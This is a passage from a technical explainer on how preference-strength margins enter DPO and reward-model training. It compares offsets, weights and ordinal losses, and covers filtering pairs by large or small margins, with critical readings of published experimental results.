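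and the loss is its negative logarithm. Suppose the model has placed "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5. A pair with that rating has a loss of 1.4 if its margin is 1 and of 4.0 if its margin is 5. An offset loss would be lower at 5 than at 1, whatever the rating. Only the strongest rating has no upper limit here.

If the model already puts every pair in the right range, scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. The full loss includes a penalty on the squared thresholds to prevent this.

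*ξ-DPO* (2026) turns SimPO's offset, γ, into a target. It minimizes the distance between the reward gap and γ, then replaces the gap with a ratio that must lie between −1 and 1. Developers can choose a suitable target, ξ, from the distribution of gaps before training, so they don't have to tune β and γ together.

### Weights

The simplest weight multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced it as the scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

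$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Using *m* as a weight has the same effect as putting two copies of each "better" pair and three of each "much better" pair in the dataset. The weight changes how much a pair counts relative to other pairs, but not how large its margin should be. In the voting example, a weight of 3 on every vote leaves the loss lowest at 1.1, because it multiplies both sides equally.

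Adjusting β changes both. In β-DPO, from 2024, Junkang Wu and colleagues give each training batch its own β:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\big[1 + s\,(\bar h - h_0)\big]$$

where $\bar h$ is the batch's average log-ratio gap, $h_0$ is a threshold and $s$ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. Batches with large gaps get a higher β, which limits how far the policy moves, and batches with small gaps get a lower one. The method also samples pairs within each batch, favoring those whose gap is close to $h_0$.

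Rho criticizes the formula because it applies the same β to easy and hard pairs in a batch, and because β can become negative. With a base β of 0.1, $s$ = 0.5 and an average gap 3 below the threshold, the batch gets a β of −0.05. The loss would then push the chosen response's likelihood down.

### Offset against weight on the same data

Three studies have tested the two forms on identical pairs. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward models on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, starting either from scratch or from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

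| Starting point | Plain loss | Offset | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| From the rating model | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

The weighted loss scored highest both times and was the only loss to improve on the rating model alone, which scored 93.0%. But the differences are about one point, and the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, which makes small gaps on that benchmark hard to trust.

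Their explanation is that the offset penalizes correct predictions. If annotators rated one response "much better" than the other and the model gives the pair a margin of 1, the offset loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss could move the model away from a correct prediction. But the gradient on that pair still increases its margin, so the offset can't reverse the prediction directly. Any damage would have to come from the effect on other pairs, which have less influence on training.

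Afsharrad and colleagues compared several losses on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. This gives six comparisons on each of two accuracy tests for reward models, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Here are the averages.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
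| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The weight beat the offset in five of six cases on RewardBench but lost to it in four of six on RM-Bench. Individual results vary much more than the averages. On HelpSteer2 and RewardBench, the offset led by 4.5 points with Llama and trailed by 5.1 with Mistral. The study used only one random seed per setting, so its results give no good reason to prefer either form.

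Ordinal regression had the best score in seven of the twelve comparisons. The researchers also tested whether it learns the strength of preferences, by having models predict the human rating on a seven-level scale for 448 held-out pairs. Ordinal regression predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time. The other losses, with thresholds fitted after training, did so 10.9% to 16.1% of the time. These baselines look too weak to prove much, because a model that always answered "tie" would beat all of them if ties are about as common in the test pairs as in the original HelpSteer2 preference annotations (22%).

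Chittepu and colleagues provide the clearest contrast for policies. They used UltraFeedback's score differences in DPO, either as offsets or as weights. The numbers are win rates against plain DPO, as judged by UltraRM.

| Training | Offset | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model, full dataset, one pass | 61.3% | 53.7% |
| 3B model, full dataset, two passes | 56.1% | 59.5% |
| 8B model, full dataset, one pass | 59% | 52% |
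| 3B model, 5,000 pairs | 56.9% | 50.7% |

The offset performs clearly better than the weight after one pass but worse after two. The weight also gives slightly higher accuracy in classifying test pairs, with 72.1% against 71.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model on the full dataset, and 64.0% against 61.3% on 5,000 pairs.

An offset may work partly like extra training. It keeps widening the margins of pairs that a weighted loss has almost stopped changing, so the policy moves further from the reference in the same number of steps. A second pass then helps the weighted version catch up but takes the offset version too far. This would also explain why offsets help policies more than reward models, since doubling a policy's implicit margins changes what it writes, while doubling all of a reward model's margins leaves its rankings unchanged. The experiments weren't designed to test this, and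 the researchers used the same learning rate for every loss, which may have suited some losses better than others.

Wang and colleagues tuned each loss separately when they trained 70-billion-parameter policies with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% with an offset and 41.0% with a weight, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the three policies scored within 0.3 points of each other, and all scored below the model they started from. Wang and colleagues rank the weighted version first, but these results don't show that it is better than the other two.

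The offset version worked best with a KL penalty of 0.001, which may explain why the offset made so little difference. If this penalty is the β in the loss, an offset of 3 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 3,000, far more than the policy is likely to reach. Δ would then stay close to zero, and the gradient weights would stay near 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three ratings throughout training, so the offset would act only as a mild weight. Because the effect of an offset depends on β, an offset is hard to interpret unless β is reported with it.

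### Offsets from other pairs

Preferences over preferences (PoP) takes the offset for a stronger preference from the model's own margin on a weaker one. For DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}_{[0,10]}(\hat\Delta_{\text{weak}})\big]\Big)$$

The operator sg, for stop-gradient, makes training treat the offset as a fixed number. Without it, training could reduce the loss by shrinking or even reversing the model's margin on the weaker pair. The hat on Δ means that the offset is computed with a slowly changing average of the policy's past parameters, so it doesn't jump at every step. Clipping keeps the offset between 0 and 10. Chittepu and colleagues added the average and the clipping because the loss fluctuated and could explode without them. The extra computation is one forward pass per step.

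This adapts the scale of the offsets to the policy. Early in training, all margins are close to zero, so the offsets are too, and they grow only as fast as the policy's margins. Score differences apply at full size from the first step. On the full UltraFeedback dataset, the version that draws pairs at random also learned the strength of preferences slightly better. The rank correlation between its implicit margins and UltraFeedback's score differences was 0.37, compared with 0.35 when the score differences served as offsets and 0.30 for plain DPO.

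The advantage seems largest with little data, but longer training may explain part of it. The researchers trained on 7,500 pairs and varied the number of comparisons between those pairs. The results are single win rates against plain DPO.

| Comparisons | PoP, random |
|---|---|
| 7,500 | 57% |
| 15,000 | 71% |
| 30,000 | 77% |
| 60,000 | 77% |
| 120,000 | 72% |

Using the score differences as offsets gave 60% after one pass through the same pairs. With an equal number of training examples, PoP did slightly worse. Its 17-point lead appears only with four to eight times as many examples. A fair test with 7,500 pairs would need to give every method the same number of steps.

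Chittepu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why training mostly on strong preferences writes better responses than giving weak ones equal space. For linear reward functions, they derive an error bound that grows with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i^2}}$$

A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to this sum as a hundred pairs with a margin of 1. The bound is only a rough guide, because language models aren't linear reward functions.

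### Margin Adaptive DPO

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO, from 2025, also takes its margins from a model, but it uses them as weights and increases the effect of small margins instead of large ones. A reward model trained on the same pairs first gives each pair a signed explicit margin, $m$. The DPO loss for the pair then gets the weight

$$w(m) = \frac{\sigma(c\,m)}{\sigma(m)} \quad \text{if } m > -\tau, \qquad w(m) = 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

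The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small margins, equals 1 at the threshold τ and falls below 1 for large margins. Rho proves that without the cap at −τ, and with a perfect reward model, the best policy has an implicit margin of $c\,m$, so it exaggerates subtle preferences and understates obvious ones.

The words "amplify" and "dampen" don't make clear how the weights achieve this. The table uses $c$ = 4 for a small margin and 0.5 for a large one.

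| Explicit margin | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| −10 | 147 without the cap, 1 with it |

With a true margin of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of labels will favor the better response and 27% the worse one. Multiplying by the weights changes this split to 98% and 2%, which is what a margin of 4 would produce. Most of the change comes from giving almost no weight to labels that contradict the reward model, because no pair with a positive margin can have a weight above 2.

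By contrast, an easy pair with a large margin keeps almost its full weight. The dampening comes from giving very large weight to the rare labels that contradict the reward model. Rho caps those weights to keep training stable, but with this $c$ the cap also removes nearly all of the dampening.

In the main experiment, Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the TL;DR summaries. A judge model compared summaries of 1,000 posts twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Margin Adaptive DPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68 points against IPO, 31 to 35 against plain DPO, and 2 to 11 against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. β-DPO needs no reward model, so most of the gain over plain DPO did not require one.

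Rho also tested the two halves of the method separately against the original Qwen model.

| Version | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Weights for large margins only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Weights for small margins only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. But the small-margin weights also reduce the influence of pairs with negative margins, where the reward model scores the rejected response higher, so the gain could come from cleaner labels. Increasing the weight of pairs with small positive margins while leaving the weight of negative-margin pairs at 1 would distinguish the two explanations.

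### When the margin is wrong

The worst error is a reversed label with a high rating. Suppose the policy correctly favors one response by 2, but the dataset marks the other as "much better", with *m* = 3. Relative to the wrong label, Δ is −2. The gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude 0.88 under the plain loss, 0.99 with the offset and 2.64 under the weighted loss. The offset adds little damage at first but prolongs it. Once the policy favors the wrong response by 2, the gradient has fallen to 0.12 under the plain loss and 0.36 under the weighted loss, but is still 0.73 with the offset. Under a squared error with a target of 3, the gradient starts at 10 and reaches zero only when the policy favors the wrong response by 3.

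Wang and colleagues argue that weighting should be more robust than an offset because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the lowest weight. The gradients at Δ = 0 support this, since a "much better" pair has three times the gradient of a "slightly better" one under the weighted loss, but only 1.3 times with an offset. The argument fails if the errors fall on pairs with large margins, as when a reward model confidently prefers an incorrect answer. Reward model errors also affect Margin Adaptive DPO, which nearly removes a correct label's effect on training if the reward model is wrong about a small margin.

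When only the size of the margin is wrong, a weight makes the pair count too much or too little but doesn't train the policy toward a wrong margin. An offset that is too large keeps training the policy on a pair it has already learned. Size errors do the most harm in a target, because a target that is too low trains the policy to reduce a justified margin.

Most remedies limit the effect of a bad margin. Clipping does this for PoP, and the bounded ratio limits the target in ξ-DPO. Clipping also turns a negative offset into zero, so a pair that the model currently misranks can't reduce the margin required of a stronger one. The learned thresholds in ordinal regression instead protect against consistent bias in how annotators use the scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted up to 100% of the ratings by one level, RewardBench averages stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on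 clean data. Replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones also did no measurable harm.

Another approach uses the policy's own margin, Δ, to judge how reliable a label is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures agreement between the policy and a label as tanh(Δ/2), which runs from −1 for a confident contradiction to 1 for confident agreement. DPO's gradient weight is (1 − tanh(Δ/2))/2, so plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the policy most strongly contradicts. These pairs are the most useful for training if their labels are right and the most harmful if they are wrong, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

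Rho tested the cap in Margin Adaptive DPO by inverting the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large margins, and turning off gradient clipping. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to those of plain DPO with it. The test shows that training remains stable, but the inverted labels still count as much as they would in plain DPO, and the test doesn't show that the policy avoids learning them. Rho also proves a bound on how much errors in the reward model can change the loss, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Rho set τ to 7 in the inverted-label test, and a margin of 7 requires at least one reward of 3.5 or more in absolute value, which already makes the factor larger than a million.

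## Why do some methods keep the pairs with the largest margins?

Developers who don't trust a pair's label can drop the pair instead of changing its weight in the loss. Some keep only the pairs with the largest margins, mainly because they expect wrong labels to be most common where the two responses are nearly equal. If they are right, dropping the close pairs removes most of the errors.

### The label-noise argument

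Suppose an annotator perceives the true margin *m* plus a random error ζ, and marks whichever response then seems better. The label is wrong when the error is negative and larger in magnitude than the margin. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates annotators this way, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead sets the probability of a correct label to σ(*m*), following psychological models in which people more often confuse options of similar value. The table shows how often labels are wrong under each paper's model.

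| True margin | Normal errors | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 38% |
| 1 | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 12% |
| 3 | below 0.01% | 5% |

These rates follow from assumptions, not from measurements of real annotators. In both models, the errors fall among the small margins, but the models differ in how large a margin has to be before its label is safe. That threshold depends on the size of the errors relative to the margins, which developers usually don't know.

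Small margins are also the most common. Deng and colleagues found that both explicit and implicit margins cluster around zero on TL;DR, HH and UltraFeedback. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 800 have a true margin of 0.2 and 200 have a true margin of 3. Under the logistic model, about 360 of the close pairs and 9 of the pairs with the larger margin have wrong labels. Dropping the close pairs removes nearly all the errors, but it also removes about 440 correct labels.

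The 440 correct labels outnumber the 360 wrong ones, so the close pairs contain some information. A model that sees many similar pairs can average out some of the errors. The case for dropping close pairs is therefore stronger when developers can train on only a few pairs, or when the model memorizes individual labels. Even *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), which argues for keeping close pairs, says they are more likely to be mislabeled.

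Methods can only select pairs by a scorer's estimate of the true margin. Suppose true margins and the scorer's errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A pair with a true margin of 2 is then mislabeled 2% of the time, but a pair with a measured margin of 2 is mislabeled 8% of the time if the same measurement determines the label, because some large measurements are small margins inflated by error. Using one reward model to label the pairs and another to select them helps if the two make different mistakes. If they share a bias, the pairs with the largest measured margins may be the ones where the bias is strongest.

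Annotators also disagree for reasons other than error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. The remaining quarter or so is not necessarily noise, because *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. In the case of the two wedding toasts, neither label is a mistake, and a filter that drops the pair removes a real difference in taste.

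### Shrinkage and inflation

Deng and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. They assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$$

Here φ is the list of features and ω* the list of true weights. A pair's true margin is then $m = \langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle$, where Δφ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The label depends on *m* + ζ, but the learner doesn't observe ζ. It fits its own weights ω by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, which is lowest when

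$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\sigma(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega \rangle) - \sigma(m + \zeta)\big)\,\Delta\phi\Big] = 0$$

Without errors, ω = ω* solves this equation. With errors, the solution moves toward zero, for the following reason:

1. Take a pair with a true margin of 2 and an error that is equally likely to be +1 or −1.
2. The probability that the better response wins is σ(3) = 0.95 in one case and σ(1) = 0.73 in the other.
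3. The average is 0.84, which is lower than σ(2) = 0.88. The logistic curve flattens toward the top, so a helpful error adds less than a harmful one takes away.
4. The learner fits the average, and a probability of 0.84 corresponds to a margin of only 1.67.

If the same thing happens across the dataset, all the weights are too small. In the extreme case, the errors are so large that every label is random, and the best weights are all zero.

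The derivation assumes that errors are small relative to the margin, which is false for the close pairs the filter is meant to remove. But large errors also shrink the margin if positive and negative errors are equally likely. For example, errors of +3 and −3 would reduce a margin of 2 to 0.54. It matters more that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the features. If annotators consistently favor long answers, the learner gives length too much weight, which is a different problem from shrinkage.

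It is less clear that shrinkage does much harm. Multiplying all rewards by 0.8 doesn't change any ranking. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that randomly flipping labels moved reward models' predicted probabilities toward 0.5 but, up to a point, hardly changed their performance. For a DPO policy, halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so a developer could undo pure shrinkage by lowering β, without dropping any data. Errors probably do more damage when they change the relative sizes of the weights, as they can in a finite dataset. The analysis doesn't cover that case.

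Scoring errors shrink the learned margin when all pairs are used, but keeping only the pairs with large measured margins inflates it. Suppose the true margin is 1 and the error is again +1 or −1, so a scorer measures either 2 or 0. Training on all such pairs gives a learned margin of 0.80, while training only on the pairs measured at 2 gives a learned margin of 2. The selected pairs have fewer reversed labels, but their errors mostly favor the label, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and argue that it can offset the shrinkage. Their analysis does not guarantee that the two effects are the same size, and in this example the filter changes the estimate from 20% too low to 100% too high.

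Deng and colleagues also warn that inflation may have no limit. If some set of weights ranks every selected pair correctly, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, just as widening the margin does in DPO for a pair labelled only once. Filtering makes this more likely because it removes the pairs whose labels contradict the rest. They therefore consider regularization or early stopping essential.

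Otherwise the model can produce chaotic text, as their own experiments show. In the runs with β = 0.01 where this happened, the log-likelihoods of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from −400 to −1,400 for chosen responses and from −600 to −4,600 for rejected ones. The gap between them grew by 3,000, an implicit margin of 30 even at this low β. Reducing the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, or stopping after one pass, avoided the problem.

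### Positive, near-zero and negative margins

To test whether large margins help, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on different sets of 2,000 pairs. They scored the pairs with the same Skywork and small Llama models they had used to compare the two margins. For each kind of margin, they removed extreme outliers, then took the pairs with the most positive margins, the pairs with the most negative margins, and a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1.

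The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4. The TL;DR and HH tests used 400 prompts each. The models trained on UltraFeedback answered the AlpacaEval questions, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
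| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Random 2,000 pairs | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

The label-noise argument predicts that pairs with the largest margins give the best results, near-zero pairs worse results and negative pairs the worst. The results followed this order for explicit margins on TL;DR and for both explicit and implicit margins on UltraFeedback. Near-zero pairs also did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, although some of the gaps were small.

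The implicit margins on TL;DR don't fit the argument. Their most positive pairs gave a win rate of 30.75%, well below both the near-zero pairs and the random ones. On HH, the implicit margins worked very well, but the explicit margins brought no benefit. The pairs with the most positive explicit margins scored two points below random pairs, which is within sampling error for 400 prompts. They also scored ten points below the pairs with the most positive implicit margins, which is outside sampling error. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the Skywork model's unfamiliarity with the kind of preferences in HH. Skywork was the best reward model of its size on RewardBench at the time, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will select good data.

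They explain the failure on TL;DR less specifically. One possible cause is that length affects implicit rewards, which may be higher for longer summaries even when the judge rates concise ones higher. The selector had also seen only 2,000 of the 93,000 TL;DR pairs. A large margin indicates a good pair only if the scorer's errors on that dataset are small, and the same scorer can do well on one dataset and badly on another.

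The results don't prove that label noise is why large margins help. A near-zero pair could have a wrong label, or it could be labeled correctly but teach the model very little. Correcting the labels of the near-zero pairs and training on them again would separate these explanations. The most positive pairs are also the ones where the label and the scorer agree most strongly, so training on them transfers the scorer's preferences to the policy. If GPT-4 has similar preferences, the win rate rises even if the discarded labels were correct.

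Comparing the best subset with the full dataset exaggerates the effect of filtering. On TL;DR, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost ten points, even though they should contain the same share of wrong labels. Every run made two passes through its data, so training on the full dataset used about 46 times as many examples. Some of the 30-point gap between the largest explicit margins and the full dataset may therefore come from the shorter training. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so it is also unclear how much the results vary between random seeds.

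Training on the strongly negative pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs in every case, which is the clearest sign that bad pairs do damage. The training loss on these pairs still fell about as fast as on the most positive pairs, while the loss on near-zero pairs stayed high. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. Selecting by absolute margin would mix the strongly positive and strongly negative pairs, which have opposite effects on the policy.

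With 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, larger margins helped more consistently. Deng and colleagues trained a base and an instruction-tuned version on 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and from an on-policy variant of it. In eight comparisons of length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the pairs with the largest explicit or implicit margins beat random pairs every time but beat the full dataset only five times. To get more consistent results, the researchers combined the two kinds of margin and gave low priority to any pair with a small margin of either kind.

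### Removing only the contradicted pairs

A milder filter drops a pair only if a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Djuhera and colleagues tested this filter on their five preference datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
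|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The filter helped in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Most of these benchmarks have objectively correct answers, so the gains can't come from a judge that shares the reward model's biases. For Qwen on TuluDPO, however, almost half of the average gain came from a single mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 43.1 to 49.4. The reward model's training data also included UltraFeedback, so the model may have learned some of the labelling errors it was supposed to find.

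Djuhera and colleagues also used the filter to build UltraMix, a mixture of 190,000 pairs from all five datasets. The full recipe, which also selects by prompt quality and task, scored 56.0 with Llama and 62.1 with Qwen. Without the reward filter, the scores fell to 52.9 and 58.8. With only the reward filter, they were even lower, at 51.7 and 57.8, below those of the unfiltered TuluDPO dataset. Removing contradicted pairs improved each dataset on its own, but it didn't make up for a poor mix of prompts and tasks.

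Keeping only the pairs with large margins did worse than this milder filter on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human preferences. Here are the averages for Open LLM Leaderboards 1 and 2, two sets of benchmarks.

| HelpSteer3 pairs | Llama, 1 | Llama, 2 | Qwen, 1 | Qwen, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.5 | 39.2 | 65.7 | 47.4 |
| Chosen response scores higher | 64.0 | 39.6 | 66.0 | 47.7 |
| Largest 40% of reward gaps | 63.2 | 37.7 | 65.4 | 46.6 |

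Djuhera and colleagues conclude that a large gap doesn't guarantee a good training pair if the direction of the preference is unreliable or the selected data are unbalanced. The large-gap filter may also have left too few pairs, since it discarded 60% of the dataset. The researchers also tried a large-gap filter on the pooled datasets, but their reported Qwen scores for it are within 0.03 points of those for TuluDPO on all 14 benchmarks. Two different training runs are very unlikely to match so closely, so the table may contain an error.

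If a reward model or policy can detect a reversed label, developers can correct the pair instead of dropping it. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reverses the DPO update for pairs that are probably flipped, trains ambiguous pairs as ties, and postpones decisions about low-confidence pairs. Removing the reversal step was one of the two changes that reduced performance most. But wrongly correcting a pair does more harm than wrongly dropping it, because it trains the policy in the wrong direction.

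Strict filters can also remove the hardest prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter for coding data in which earlier versions of Llama 3 could give each response one point for correctness and one for style. Meta kept only responses with both points, and benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with challenging prompts. Meta then revised some responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. This filter scored individual responses rather than preference margins, but a margin filter could have the same effect if good and bad answers to hard prompts are difficult to tell apart.

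## Why do others keep the pairs with the smallest margins?

Qi and colleagues train on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They argue that a model learns little from a pair if it can already tell the two responses apart. Researchers who favor large margins assume that pairs with small margins often have wrong labels, but Qi and colleagues worry more about wasting training on pairs that teach the model little.

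### The argument from gradients and entropy

The first part of the argument rests on DPO's gradient weight, σ(−Δ), which shrinks as a pair's margin grows. Qi and colleagues add an argument about uncertainty. If $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ is the model's probability that the chosen response is better, the entropy of this prediction is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at one bit, when the margin is 0 and the model gives each response an equal chance of being preferred. The model should therefore learn the most from pairs with small margins.

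| Margin Δ | Gradient weight | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Gradient weight and entropy both fall as a positive margin grows. As the margin drops further below zero, the gradient weight keeps rising but the entropy falls. At a margin of −4, the entropy is low and the gradient weight is high because the model strongly favors the response labeled as worse.

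Qi and colleagues' theory excludes negative margins as undesirable. But their algorithm ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects the most negative ones first and probably never reaches those near zero. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit reward models ranked about 35% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set in the opposite order to their labels. If the model used for selection does this for more than 10% of a dataset, the lowest 10% of pairs all have negative margins. The method would then select the pairs whose labels conflict most strongly with an aligned model's implicit rewards, and the entropy argument would not apply to them.

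High entropy doesn't guarantee that a model can learn something useful from a pair, either. Annotators split 60 to 40 over both the wedding toasts and the drug doses, so a model that predicts their votes correctly has an entropy of 0.97 bits on each. The model learns which dose is safe from a correct label on the doses, but it learns only one annotator's taste from a label on the toasts. Entropy is better suited to choosing which unlabeled pairs to send to annotators, because nobody knows the answer yet.

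### Large updates and useful updates

The gradient weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, which can be small when the responses are nearly identical. In the two recipes that differ by one spelling mistake, every token before the mistake has the same context in both responses, so those tokens' contributions cancel. A pair can therefore have a margin of 0 and still produce only a small update.

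The weights are also specific to the selector model. When DPO starts on the target model, every pair has the same weight, so the selector's margins can only predict which pairs will keep a high weight as the target trains. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how similar the two models are.

Even a large update on the target can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much a pair helps with an influence function, which approximates the effect of training on that pair on the loss for a separate validation set. For DPO, a pair's influence is

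$$I = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big\langle v,\; \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big\rangle$$

where $v$ is the average direction in which the validation pairs would move the model. The inner product is positive if the pair pushes the model in a similar direction and negative if it pushes the other way. A high gradient weight makes a helpful pair more helpful and a harmful pair more harmful.

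The researchers divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued DPO on each group separately. On the lowest-influence group, the training loss fell, but the loss on 300 test pairs rose and the average test margin dropped below zero. The middle group gave the steadiest improvement. Training on the highest-influence group eventually raised the test loss too, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a narrow set of preferences.

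Implicit margins correlated positively with influence, at 0.67 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so pairs with low margins tended to have low influence despite their large gradient weights. This is evidence against choosing the pairs with the smallest margins, but the models had already trained on these pairs. A low margin on a pair that a model has seen and failed to learn may be a stronger sign of a bad label than a low margin on a new pair.

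*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights directly. It cites earlier work that found DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, even though DPO gives them the largest weights. Multiplying the loss by $1-p$, which emphasizes misranked pairs even more, gave worse results than plain DPO. Multiplying it by $p^{0.05}$, which reduces that emphasis, gave better results. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7%, against 48.2% for DPO, with an 8B Llama 3 model, and 22.5% against 20.6% with a 7B Mistral model.

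The two changes differ greatly in strength. The factor $1-p$ also cuts the gradient weight of a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 2 from 0.12 to 0.03, so the model may have done worse because it learned too little from easy pairs. FocalPO doesn't favor easy pairs much either. With an exponent γ = 0.05, its gradient weight is

$$p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1+\gamma \ln p)$$

Liu and colleagues describe this curve as highest for margins close to zero, but the formula puts the peak at about −2.2, where the weight is 0.71, compared with 0.47 at a margin of 0. The weight falls furthest below DPO's for the most badly misranked pairs. At a margin of −10, it is 0.30, while DPO's is almost 1. Moderately misranked pairs still get the most weight, so the result is compatible with difficult pairs being useful up to a point.

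### Training on the lowest 10%

Qi and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback and three other datasets: SHP, which contains 385,000 human preferences, and the synthetic Skywork and RLHFlow collections, with 77,000 and 100,000 pairs. The procedure has three steps:

1. An aligned Llama 3 model and its supervised checkpoint give each pair a signed implicit margin.
2. The algorithm keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.
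3. A different model trains on these pairs. For DPO, it is the supervised version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. For reward modeling, it is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Full dataset | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 17.84 | 16.58 |
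| Skywork | 20.56 | 18.13 | 19.60 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 18.44 | 17.53 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.74 | 18.57 |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset, but most of the improvement didn't depend on selection. Tulu 3 scored 2.57% before DPO, and training on a random tenth of the data raised that to between 16.6% and 19.6%. Choosing the lowest margins added another 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test questions, a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of these leads is convincing by itself. All four favor the lowest margins, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

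The comparisons with the full dataset are harder to interpret. On Skywork, the selected pairs beat the full dataset by 2.4 points, but random pairs also beat it by 1.5 points, so some of the selected pairs' lead could come from using less data. On UltraFeedback, the selected pairs gave a raw win rate of 19.52%, compared with 16.82% for the full dataset. That lead disappears with length control, which suggests that it came from longer answers.

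### Better on hard chat, worse on reasoning

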